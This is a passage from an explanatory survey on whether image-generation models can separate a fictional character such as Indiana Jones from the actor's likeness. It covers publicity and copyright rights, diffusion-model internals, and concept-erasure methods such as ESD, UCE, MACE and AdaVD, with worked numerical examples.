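# Whether generative models can separate a fictional character from a real person's likeness

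## Characters, performers and what it means to separate them

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Companies and researchers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, in which many fictional characters have the face of one particular actor. Indiana Jones, the archaeologist in a film series that began in 1981, looks like Harrison Ford in nearly every photograph captioned with the character's name, so a user who asks for Indiana Jones will often get Ford's likeness too. Researchers have built many methods for removing a chosen person or character from a trained model, but a character who shares a face with a living performer is difficult for these methods to handle.

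In *AI image generation is getting crazy good*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one user asked OpenAI's Sora service for a scene from Indiana Jones in 1980s fashions, with a red leather jacket, parachute pants and a sweatband instead of the hat. The prompt didn't name an actor, but Sora returned a good likeness of Harrison Ford, even without the hat. A second user pasted the same words into OpenAI's 4o model, which Sora also used, and got a man whose face the user couldn't quite place. Two images are too few to estimate how often either result occurs, but they show that the same prompt can produce both.

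The prompt does not have to name the character, either. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023), a long legal study of generative AI and copyright, shows the image service Midjourney drawing Indiana Jones from a request for an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora. Hubschmann (2025) used a very similar request as the title of a post in the newsletter *The AI Underwriter*, and people on the forum Hacker News argued over the result. One of them, MgB2, pointed out that the words left the model free to draw a woman, another period or another kind of hat, yet the picture looked like an Indiana Jones publicity photo, including Ford's face. Another commenter answered that anyone playing charades would have guessed Indiana Jones from the same clues. Both commenters can be right, because the description is enough to identify the character and the model then adds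 Ford's face, which the prompt did not mention.

### Three kinds of character

A live-action character, such as Indiana Jones, is a fictional character whose best-known appearance is that of a real performer. The performer's likeness is the set of features by which viewers or listeners recognise that person. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) reviewed more than a century of legal disputes over people's images and concluded that no single physical trait determines what counts as a likeness. A picture contains someone's likeness if viewers can identify the person in it.

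Live-action characters are hard to separate from their performers, even in principle, because viewers recognize the character largely by the actor's likeness. Without Harrison Ford's likeness, Indiana Jones is reduced to a hat, a jacket and a whip. A stranger in that outfit could be a new actor playing Indiana Jones or a man at a costume party, and only viewers can judge which.

Drawn and masked characters don't pose this difficulty. Mickey Mouse has no performer's face, and Darth Vader's helmet hides the one underneath. Such characters can be just as hard to keep out of a model's output. Lee and colleagues got Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, from the words "ice princess", and they reproduce a case in which a Midjourney user asked for a golden robot that was not C-3PO and got one very like him. But whether a developer removes or keeps Elsa and C-3PO, no actor's face is affected. Voices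 are an exception. Darth Vader speaks with the voice of James Earl Jones, so a video model that generates audio involves a performer's likeness again.

Several actors have played characters such as Batman and James Bond, but a model trained on images of all the Bonds may still settle on one typical Bond. The evidence for this in *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) is indirect. The training photographs of Samuel L. Jackson vary widely in age, hair and beard, yet the model's pictures of him all show a middle-aged, bald man with little or no beard. This is only a parallel, since Jackson is one man at different ages, but it suggests that a model may not preserve the variety in its training images. Batman should be much easier than Bond to give a new actor, because his cowl covers most of his face and artists have drawn him in comic books for decades, whereas Bond wears a dinner jacket, like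 thousands of other men in photographs.

### Two owners

Copyright in a character and a performer's right in their own likeness usually have different owners. A studio typically holds the copyright, which is governed by federal law in the United States and protects original expression. A face is not original expression. Lee and colleagues explain that even the copyright in a portrait photograph covers the photographer's lighting and framing but not the shape of the sitter's face. The performer relies instead on the right of publicity, a right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or appearance, which exists almost entirely in state law and varies considerably between states. A company can therefore have permission to use a character but not the performer's likeness, as in the dispute over airport-bar robots that resembled two characters from the sitcom *Cheers*. The licence that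 Disney announced for OpenAI in December 2025 covered characters but excluded performers' faces and voices. Performers have weaker protection in some other countries. Bariach and colleagues note that the United Kingdom does not formally recognise personality rights, though other legal claims cover some misuse. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* reported on 30 November 2026 that Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other actors were demanding urgent action against deepfakes, realistic AI-generated fakes of real people.

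### Three tests of separation

Because the two owners want different things, "separating" a character from an actor can mean three different things as well.

An actor who objects to a model wants it to remove the person and keep the character, or at least has no objection to the character. A request for Harrison Ford should no longer produce Ford, while a request for Indiana Jones should still produce a recognisable Indiana Jones. But if Jones still has Ford's face, the model has only stopped responding to the actor's name and can still reproduce his likeness, which is unlikely to satisfy him. The same problem arises with other actors. *SELECT* (2025), a paper on erasure methods, includes Ford in its list of celebrities to erase, along with Chris Evans, Hugh Jackman and Johnny Depp, each of whom has at least one role that many people would recognise from the costume alone.

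A studio wants the reverse, which is to remove the character and keep the person. Prompts for "Indiana Jones" or for an archaeologist with a whip and fedora should no longer produce the character, but a prompt for Ford in a suit at a film premiere should produce the same likeness as before. This ought to be easier for Ford than for an actor whom the public knows from a single part, because a model can learn his face separately from the character, using the many captioned photographs of him out of costume.

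Anyone with a licence for the character but no agreement with the actor needs to keep the character and give it a new face, which we can call "recasting". *Face0* (2023) describes a simple version of this, a model that accepts a numerical description of a face alongside the prompt. If the user keeps the prompt and the random starting point fixed and changes only the face description, the model produces the same picture with a different face. However, the paper's examples include stock photos of doctors, chief executives and programmers, and those prompts have no famous face for the new one to replace.

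Film posters are a closer match. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), Aerni, Swanson and colleagues found that ChatGPT, running GPT-5, could redraw nine famous posters almost exactly from memory, except for the actors' faces. The faces often looked detached from the rest of the poster, and the team guesses that OpenAI blurs faces in its training images for privacy. If so, a developer had already tried to teach a model the costume and the composition without the person. This only partly worked, because the faces were still often recognisable.

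### How a diffusion model turns words into a picture

Much of the research on removing people and characters concerns diffusion models, and in particular Stable Diffusion, an openly available family that dates from 2022. To train one, developers take a captioned image, compress it into a smaller array of numbers called a latent, and add random noise. A neural network then has to work out what noise they added. Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *RealEra*, write the error that training reduces in a form equivalent to

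E ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise actually added, ε̂ is the network's estimate of it, z is the noisy latent, t marks how far the noising has gone, c is the encoded caption, and E means the average over many examples.

Producing a new picture runs the process the other way:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for its words in context.
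2. The program fills a latent with pure random noise.
3. The network estimates the noise, and it consults the prompt through cross-attention. Each location in the noisy latent yields a query (Q), and each piece of the prompt yields a key (K) and a value (V). The better a query matches a key, the more of that piece's value flows to that location: softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the keys and softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one.
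4. The program subtracts some of the estimated noise and repeats the previous step, often dozens of times. A decoder then expands the clean latent into a full-size image.

When a training image captioned "Indiana Jones" shows Harrison Ford in a fedora, the network reduces its error by learning to draw both the hat and Ford's face. The training error doesn't distinguish the character's features from the actor's. Cross-attention might link the word "fedora" mostly to the top of the head, but nothing prevents it from linking "Indiana Jones" to the face.

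Findings about Stable Diffusion may not apply to some current generators, which work differently. Janus-Pro, the open model that Aerni and colleagues used for controlled experiments, produces an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model produces text. Aerni and colleagues also cite evidence that ChatGPT represents images and text in a common space.

### Concept erasure and its measures

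Concept erasure means changing a trained image model, or its internal activations, so that it no longer produces a chosen person, character, style or object. Many methods redirect that target concept to a harmless substitute, called the anchor concept. In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), the anchor for every celebrity is "person", while Mickey Mouse becomes "cartoon" and the *Star Wars* robot R2-D2 becomes "robot". Indiana Jones has no equally obvious anchor. Using "person" would erase the character along with the actor's likeness, and "archaeologist with a whip" may still produce images of Harrison Ford.

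The main obstacle is entanglement, in which two concepts share internal representations, so changing one changes the other. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) attributes the difficulty of erasing celebrities to a general face pattern that all identities share, so removing one person easily disturbs others. Drawn characters could present a similar problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that blocking Elsa might mean steering a model away from blond cartoon characters in blue dresses, which would also keep it from generating Cinderella and Alice in Wonderland. Ford and Indiana Jones overlap far more than any of these pairs do.

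Researchers judge an erasure by its efficacy (whether the target is gone when the prompt names it), its specificity (whether other concepts survive) and its generality (whether the target is also gone when the prompt uses synonyms or associations). These goals conflict, as Liu and colleagues found when they erased "automobile" from Stable Diffusion. With the simplest version of their method, a classifier still found a car in 3.4% of pictures when the prompt used the word itself and in 22.7% when it used synonyms, and it recognised the other nine kinds of object about 99% of the time. Extending the erasure to neighbouring concepts cut the synonym figure to 3.2% but lowered recognition of the other objects to 88.2%. Their full method, which also protects more distant concepts, left a car in 4.8% of the synonym pictures and kept recognition of the other objects at 97.5%.

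Generality results for actors need careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues built their associated prompts for celebrities from well-known character names and honorary titles, then checked whether the celebrity appeared in the images. A model that responds to a character's name with a picture of nobody in particular passes this test, but it fails a test that requires removing the person while keeping the character.

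The scores themselves come from a handful of tools:

- A celebrity classifier names the famous face in a picture. Many papers use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, and want low accuracy for the erased person and high accuracy for everyone else.
- Face-embedding similarity uses a face-recognition network such as ArcFace to turn each face into a list of numbers, then measures the angle between two lists. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports an identity similarity score for five public figures in generated video.
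- CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a piece of text, according to CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. For an erased concept, lower is better.
- FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a low figure means that pictures of a retained concept have changed little. After the erasure of Bruce Lee, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* reports an FID of 5.89 for Tom Cruise, against 13.11 with an earlier method.
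- LPIPS compares two individual images through a neural network's internal features, as an approximation of how different they look to a person.
- Human or model judges answer a question about the picture. In *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) a model scores from 0 to 4 whether a celebrity is still present, with 2 for some resemblance in features such as hair or face outline. Aerni and colleagues also used a model to grade their posters, but repeated the grading three times and checked the results by hand.

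These tools work better when the things being separated occupy different parts of the image. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) generates pictures of two celebrities together, erases one, and uses LPIPS to check that the rest of the image stays the same. Ford and Indiana Jones, however, occupy the same part of the image. A CLIP score for "Indiana Jones" could stay high because of the hat and whip, regardless of the face, and a celebrity classifier could show that Ford's likeness is gone even if the character is gone too. Evaluating a recasting therefore requires two measurements of the same image, one showing that the face no longer matches Ford's and another showing that viewers still see Indiana Jones.

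## Evidence from inside models: how a role and a face become linked

Some captions on training photographs of Harrison Ford name both the actor and the character ("Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones"), some name only the character, and captions on pictures from premieres and interviews usually name only the actor. All of these pictures show Ford's face, so a model learns to predict it from either name.

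The names still differ in what else they predict. P(Ford's face | "Indiana Jones") is close to 1, because very few photographs show the character with anyone else's face. P(fedora | "Harrison Ford") is much lower, because Ford has played other parts and goes to premieres without the hat. A model therefore gets plenty of evidence that Ford can appear without the hat, but almost none that Indiana Jones can appear without Ford's face.

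In Stable Diffusion, the link can form in both the text encoder and the network that generates the image. The first versions use the text encoder from CLIP, which was trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. If a character's name and an actor's name often appear with the same face, the encoder may therefore give them related embeddings before the image network receives either one. The image network then learns what to draw for each embedding from its own training set of captioned pictures.

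### How many photographs a model needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures of a person a model needs in its training data before it can reproduce that person's face. They call this number the imitation threshold. The direct way to find it would be to train one model after another with different numbers of pictures of the same person. The team put the cost of that at about $10 million for one person with 100,000 available pictures. They worked with existing Stable Diffusion models instead, and compared people who appear in the training data at very different rates:

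1. They collected 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, from the obscure to the very famous.
2. For each person, they searched the training captions for the name and used a face-recognition network to discard pictures of anyone else. This step matters, because on average only about 60% of the pictures whose caption mentioned a person or an artist's style actually contained it.
3. They generated 1,000 close-up portraits of each person and measured how closely the faces matched the training photographs.
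4. They sorted the people by number of photographs and used a standard change-detection algorithm to find the count at which the match score first jumps.

They repeated the procedure for 400 classical and 400 modern art styles, with a network that compares styles instead of faces. The thresholds, in number of training images, were:

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
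|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper puts the overall threshold at 200 to 600 images, although the range for classical styles starts well below that. As a check, fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of whom were above the threshold, and their ratings agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time. The team suspects that version 2.1 needs more pictures because it has a different text encoder. But version 2.1 also had a larger training set, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

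The method assumes that two people with the same number of photographs are equally easy to learn, which is only roughly true. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 pictures, but the model doesn't reproduce her well, perhaps because she is alone in only six of them. Film stills often show several actors at once, so a model might need many more than a few hundred stills to learn a supporting character. Indiana Jones almost certainly appears in far more pictures than any of these thresholds.

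Exceptions in the other direction are more relevant to roles. Only 172 pictures carried the name "Thandiwe Newton", too few for a good likeness, yet the model's pictures resembled her far more than those of other celebrities with similar counts. This was because another 12,177 pictures showed her under the name "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same embedding. A character's name could similarly work as an alias for an actor. But "Indiana Jones" and "Harrison Ford" look nothing alike as text, so a model would have to learn the connection from the pictures.

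As a side check, Verma and colleagues searched 100,000 random training images for ten celebrities, whether or not the captions named them. Johnny Depp's face turned up in nine, and only one of those captions mentioned him. The team regards the other eight as negligible because they are such a small share of the sample, but the same share of the full dataset would be roughly 184,000 pictures of Depp. Nine pictures are a very small sample, and we don't know what the captions that left out his name said. If some of them said "Jack Sparrow", the model could learn Depp's face under the name of a role, and a count of captions with "Johnny Depp" would miss those pictures.

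Below the threshold, a model still draws a face. *NAMESAKES* (2026) calls this identity fabrication, where the model makes up a plausible face from whatever the name suggests, such as a nationality. To help tell memorised faces from invented ones, the project collected the names and faces of more than a thousand public figures at all levels of fame, and paired each name with an altered version spelled similarly. The distinction matters for recasting because a developer who removes Ford's face from Indiana Jones would want an invented face in its place, not another real person's.

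Even far above the threshold, a model may learn only one typical look for a person, as it did with Samuel L. Jackson. Verma and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each person's generated pictures with only the ten closest training photographs, because a comparison with all of them would have understated the likeness. A diffusion model that fitted its data perfectly would draw James Bond with each actor's face in proportion to that actor's share of the Bond photographs. If a real model usually draws Bond with one face, it may still be able to draw him with another.

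### Units that respond to people and characters

The idea that a single cell might represent a person comes from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. In one patient, a neuron in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

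The paper reports that the neuron also responded to Berry in costume as Catwoman, the comic-book character she played in a 2004 film, but not to pictures of Catwoman "that were not her". The neuron therefore responded to the performer rather than the role. This is only one neuron in one patient, and the paper doesn't show the data for the other Catwoman pictures. Scientific American later wrote that the neuron fired at the masked Catwoman if the patient knew it was Berry, but the paper says only that patients reported after the experiments whether they had recognised the images.

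Other neurons were less selective. The same team found one that responded to seven different photographs of Jennifer Aniston. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, when Aniston wasn't in the picture. Names and pictures do not always share a neuron. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, only 86 of which also responded to the matching written name.

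Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found comparable units in the part of CLIP that processes images. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, his secret identity Peter Parker, spiders and the printed word "spider". They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for the show *Friends* also fires for her. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units. Its representation of Mike Pence, for instance, includes a weak response from a Donald Trump unit. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, adds that the team never found a unit for San Francisco, even though CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there.

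Finding a single unit for Indiana Jones, or failing to find one, would therefore prove little. Also, these units are in CLIP's image network, whereas Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder.

Some recent work still looks for single neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) lists neurons in language models that match particular people, and marks the ones for Barack Obama and Michael Jackson as trustworthy but not the ones for Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali. For diffusion models, *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that neurons are too coarse a target, because one neuron may represent several concepts and changing it can damage the others. It instead uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) used the same tool in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving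 Identity Unlearning* and found that the features most specific to a celebrity in Stable Diffusion's text encoder are active mainly at the words of the name. We would most like to know whether the words "Indiana Jones" activate any of Harrison Ford's features, which an experiment on celebrity names can't show.

*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) studies larger units, whole blocks of layers, in two newer image models, PixArt-α and SANA. Copyrighted content depends heavily on a few blocks, while knowledge about animals is spread across more of them. A developer could use this to decide where to intervene, but a block is large enough to hold both a character and the actor's face.

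### Association is not inseparability

There is strong evidence that a role and a face are associated, meaning that they occur together in the training data and a model has learned to produce them together. They would be inseparable only if no change to the model's internal representation could alter one without altering the other. Association alone doesn't establish this, because the representation also depends on how the network learns.

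*Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (Kim, Hannan and Kenyon, 2017) describes an early experiment in which two small networks received the same photographs of faces, paired with images of the printed names. In one network, units competed and only a few could be active at a time. This network developed single units that responded to both a face and the matching name. The other, a conventional autoencoder with an equivalent layout, did not.

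Roles that have passed from one person to another offer a more direct test. If a role were inseparable from a face, giving it a new face would damage something else, such as the model's ability to draw the previous holder. No one seems to have published this test for Bond or Batman. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) comes closest, using a closed-form edit to one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder to reassign roles. Its dataset includes public offices, such as the Prince of Wales, and live-action characters, such as Forrest Gump and Ross Geller from *Friends*.

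One edit moved the title "Prince of Wales" from Charles to William, and the researchers checked that the model still drew Charles and Harry under their own names. Across the whole test set, 93.4% of pictures from the edited prompts matched the new target, as did 86.8% of pictures from related prompts. For neighbouring prompts that the edit should not have affected, 95.4% of pictures stayed the same.

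Before the team reassigned "The President of the United States" from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the vaguer prompt "a president" occasionally produced an image of Trump. Afterwards, the same prompt and random starting points produced a generic president who was neither man, so the model could evidently draw a president without using either face.

These results are evidence against a role and a face being inseparable, but they don't show that a character can be recast successfully. The scores combine roles with objects, such as apples turned into avocados, and objects make up more than half of the dataset. The edit also works by making the representation of the role resemble that of the new person's name. This is harmless for a president, who has no distinctive costume, but it could remove everything else that makes Forrest Gump recognizable when it changes his face. The scoring wouldn't reveal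 this loss, because it only uses CLIP to check whether a picture fits the new description better than the old one.

Arad and colleagues had a related problem with a television character who had a new actor. The actor's name didn't capture the recognisable traits of the new version, so they used a picture as the target instead. But when they used a picture to turn "a doctor" into a female doctor, the edit also copied the hair and pose of the woman in the picture. Edits also easily changed faces by accident. Adding glasses to a celebrity could change the whole face, and moving the edit to a different layer helped slightly or not at all.

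### Whether the link is a fault

There is a good case for leaving the link between a character and an actor's face alone. Indiana Jones looks like Harrison Ford, so a model that draws him with a stranger's face has arguably drawn him wrongly. *ReFACT* calls such links "factual associations" and treats them as knowledge that sometimes needs updating, for example when a country elects a new president. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* similarly argues that it is unsurprising for CLIP to devote capacity to public figures, because people rely on cultural knowledge to write the internet captions it was trained on. On this view, "entanglement" is a misleading word for an association the model has learned correctly, even though Ford may have a legal interest in his face.

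This seems right for Indiana Jones, as long as the prompt names him. A developer who gives him a different face deliberately makes the model less accurate, and some users will complain, with some justification, that the result isn't Indiana Jones.

The argument is much weaker when the prompt only describes an archaeologist with a whip and a fedora, because a picture of someone else would be just as correct. It also fails for roles with several actors. At least six men have played James Bond on film, so a model that always drew the same one would give a partial answer.

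Even an accurate link between a role and a face can be changed, since *ReFACT* is designed to edit facts that a model has learned. A developer could also remove a model's ability to produce the actor's face while keeping the fact that the actor played the role. A text-only language model can correctly answer that Harrison Ford played Indiana Jones without being able to produce an image of either.

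## How concept erasure works and which part of a concept it reaches

Most erasure methods use a piece of text, such as "Harrison Ford", to define what to remove. But an actor who objects to a model wants it to stop drawing their face, and a model can draw Ford's face for prompts that never mention him. How much of the face an erasure removes depends on which part of the model the method changes and on how the changed model responds to prompts the erasure didn't target.

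The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024, and their inventors tested them on early versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer papers use them mainly as baselines, but methods from 2025 and 2026 still use much of their mathematics.

### Fine-tuning away from a name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no pictures of the target, because it uses what the model already knows:

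1. Copy the model and freeze the original.
2. Use the copy to partly generate a picture for "Harrison Ford".
3. Have the frozen model estimate the noise in this half-finished picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt.
4. Take the difference between the two estimates, which is the name's contribution, and subtract it from the empty-prompt estimate.
5. Adjust the copy until its own estimate for "Harrison Ford" matches the result.

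In symbols, the copy learns to make

ε̂(z, t, c) = ε̂_old(z, t) − η[ε̂_old(z, t, c) − ε̂_old(z, t)]

where z is the noisy latent, t the noise level and c the encoded name. ε̂_old is the frozen model's estimate, with an empty prompt where c is missing, and η sets how hard the training pushes away from the name.

Gandikota and colleagues derive this rule from a broader goal, which is to make a picture x less probable the more it fits the text c:

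P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

A film still of Indiana Jones fits the text "Harrison Ford" very well, so a model that met this goal would rarely produce one, whatever the prompt. But the training corrects the model's estimates only for prompts that contain the name. Whether the correction spreads to other prompts depends on which weights the developer trains.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u changes the other layers, which help to draw an object whether or not the prompt names it. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x removed his style from images whose prompts named him and hardly changed other artists' styles. ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from images in other artists' styles.

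A later comparison on ten kinds of object, in the MACE paper described below, shows the same difference. When the prompt used a synonym for the erased object, a classifier still recognised the object in 31.6% of pictures after erasure with ESD-x and 16.3% after erasure with ESD-u. However, ESD-u did more harm to unrelated objects. ESD-u is thus more likely to reach Ford's face in a picture of Indiana Jones, but only by changing layers also used to draw other men's faces.

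ESD also has no anchor. It pushes the model away from Ford without specifying who should appear instead. This is probably why, in the same comparison, many of its pictures of erased celebrities contained no face. *CRCE* (2025) also criticizes ESD for ignoring how the target relates to other concepts.

### Rewriting the weights in one step

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a formula. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices that turn text embeddings into the keys and values of cross-attention. In a slightly more general form than theirs, it chooses the new matrix W to minimise

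Σᵢ ‖W eᵢ − W_old eᵢ*‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖W eⱼ − W_old eⱼ‖²

The symbols mean the following:

- W_old is the original matrix and W is its replacement.
- eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th target, such as "Harrison Ford".
- eᵢ* is the embedding of that target's anchor, such as "a person".
- eⱼ is the embedding of the j-th concept to preserve, such as another actor's name.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector, here the size of the gap between the new output and the wanted one.
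- λ sets how much preservation counts against erasure. UCE uses λ = 1, and later methods let the developer choose it.

The first sum makes each target produce what its anchor used to produce, and the second keeps the preserved concepts where they were. Because every term is a square, setting the derivative to zero gives the exact minimum:

W = (Σᵢ W_old eᵢ* eᵢᵀ + λ Σⱼ W_old eⱼ eⱼᵀ)(Σᵢ eᵢ eᵢᵀ + λ Σⱼ eⱼ eⱼᵀ)⁻¹

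Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ inverts a matrix. The edit takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues erase an artist by redirecting the artist's name to "art".

This formula uses embeddings, not images. It controls the output for the listed embeddings, and it changes the output for any other prompt only to the extent that the prompt's embedding overlaps with those.

### A worked example with two numbers

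Suppose a prompt is a pair of numbers, x, and one output of the layer measures how strongly the prompt evokes Ford's face. This face strength is w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries in x and the weights w = (1, 0.8). The actor's name is e = (1, 0), so its face strength is 1. The role prompt "Indiana Jones" is r = (0.3, 0.95), so its face strength is 0.3 + 0.76 = 1.06.

We can erase the actor by setting the name's output to zero with the smallest possible change to the weights. The name uses only the first entry, so the new weights are w′ = (0, 0.8). The role prompt's face strength falls only to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is about 72% of its original value. The erasure would still look perfect in a test that used Ford's name.

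A developer might respond by erasing the role as well. We can see the effect by adding a second output for the costume, with weights (0, 1). The actor's name has a costume strength of 0, and the role prompt has 0.95. The anchor "a person" produces 0 on both outputs. Redirecting the whole role prompt to this anchor removes the face from "Indiana Jones", but it also removes the hat and whip, because the edit replaces everything the role prompt produced.

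The table compares these edits with two others. Each uses the smallest weight change that meets its conditions.

| Edit | Face from "Harrison Ford" | Face from "Indiana Jones" | Costume from "Indiana Jones" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Erase the actor's name | 0 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Erase the actor's name, preserve the role | 0 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Redirect the role to "a person" | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
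| Remove only the face from the role | 0.68 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the third row, putting "Indiana Jones" on the list of concepts to preserve also preserves Ford's face, because the formula preserves everything the prompt used to produce. The weights become (0, 1.12), and the role has its full face strength again. This step therefore fails anyone who wants to remove the actor and keep the character, although it is the natural one to take.

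The last row shows a recasting, which UCE's mathematics allows. The target output can be the role's old output minus the right amount of the actor's, here W_old(r − 1.06e), instead of the output for a phrase like "a person". Gandikota and colleagues use similarly adjusted targets to change the mix of genders and races in pictures of 35 professions without losing the profession, but they did not try this on film characters. In a real model, the actor's name is probably also slightly associated with the costume, since some photographs with his name show him in the hat, so subtracting it could weaken the character as well.

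### Adapters for a hundred people

UCE struggles when the list of targets is long. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to erase up to 100 targets at once. It starts from the observation that the text encoder mixes information between words, so information about a name spreads to the words around it. The model could still produce a puppy after the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt.

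MACE works in three stages:

1. A closed-form edit makes the surrounding words behave as if the prompt contained a generic phrase instead of the target. The target's own words keep their old keys and values for now.
2. For each target, the original model generates eight pictures, and a segmentation program marks where the target appears in them. A short training run then fits a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, which reduces the attention that those regions pay to the target's name.
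3. A second closed-form step merges all the adapters into one set of weights, so that they don't interfere with one another.

The training in the second stage concentrates on the later steps of image generation. Early steps produce only a vague outline that could become anyone, and changing them to erase Bill Clinton could also damage images of Bill Murray. The adapters trained in this stage account for most of the erasure. With the first stage alone, a celebrity detector still recognised 67.8% of the pictures of 100 erased celebrities, and with the full method it recognised 4.3%.

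Harrison Ford was one of those 100 celebrities, but every test prompt contained the celebrity's name, as in "a portrait of" or "an oil painting of" the person, and none used "Indiana Jones" instead. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms only for objects, and the erased object still appeared in 10.5% of pictures with MACE and 23.2% with UCE. They explain that objects have more precise and widely agreed synonyms than celebrities do. This is a fair reason to leave role names out of a benchmark, but the 4.3% therefore applies only to prompts that use the celebrity's name.

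The segmentation in the second stage might let a developer recast a character. The developer could use "Indiana Jones" as the target phrase and mark only the face, so that training would weaken the phrase's influence on the face but not on the hat. Lu and colleagues don't report testing this.

### Keeping everything else in place

UCE's formula balances its two sums against each other, so it always leaves some error on the preserved concepts, and this error grows with the number of targets. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes this trade-off by allowing only weight changes Δ for which Δeⱼ = 0 for every preserved embedding, which is called a null-space constraint. Fewer such changes exist as a developer preserves more concepts, so SPEED applies the constraint only to the concepts that the erasure would disturb most.

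If the candidates for preservation include an actor's roles, this selection could preserve the face that erasure is meant to remove. In the two-number example, erasing Ford's name shifts the face output of "Indiana Jones" by 0.3 but would not affect a prompt with no overlap. SPEED would therefore favour Indiana Jones for protection, and would then keep Ford's face exactly unchanged in that prompt's output.

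Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, apply a similar idea to the outputs instead of the weights. Their method, AdaVD, leaves the model unchanged and intervenes each time it generates a picture. If v is the value vector of a word in the prompt and v_t is the target's value vector, AdaVD replaces v with

v − δ (v_t·v / v_t·v_t) v_t

With δ = 1, this removes exactly the part of v that lies along v_t. In the example, the first entry of each vector represents the face and the second represents the costume. The actor's name produces (1, 0) and the role prompt produces (1.06, 0.95). The subtraction leaves (0, 0.95), which represents Indiana Jones without Ford's face. The developer only had to supply the actor's name.

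In practice δ is not fixed at 1. It depends on the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 when they have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(v_t, v) − τ)))

For celebrities, AdaVD uses s = 2, p = 100 and a threshold of τ = 0.93. The celebrity's name has a similarity of 1, so AdaVD subtracts about twice the target's component. The role prompt in the example has a similarity of 0.74, which is below the threshold, so its δ is practically zero and the face stays.

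The threshold protects concepts that are similar to the one being erased. Mickey Mouse has a similarity of 0.65 to Snoopy, and Wang and colleagues found that erasing Snoopy started to damage Mickey when they lowered the threshold. But the same threshold would also protect Indiana Jones when Harrison Ford is erased. A developer could lower it only for role prompts, but would then have to list the roles.

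### Rotating the weights instead of adding to them

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, argue that UCE and its successors are flawed because adding Δ to a matrix changes the lengths of its columns and the angles between them as well as their directions. To test which of these matters, they altered Stable Diffusion's cross-attention weights and prompted it for a picture of a cat. Halving all the weights made almost no difference. Rotating all the columns together changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture.

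This is one small experiment with one animal, but it is relevant to the 72% in the worked example. If a model still draws a normal cat at half strength, 72% of the face signal may be more than enough for a recognisable Ford. The comparison is loose because halving everything leaves the face as strong as before relative to the rest of the picture.

Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE) therefore replaces W with PW, where P is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a single target, it chooses P to minimise

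‖P W e − W e*‖² + Σⱼ ‖P W eⱼ − W eⱼ‖²

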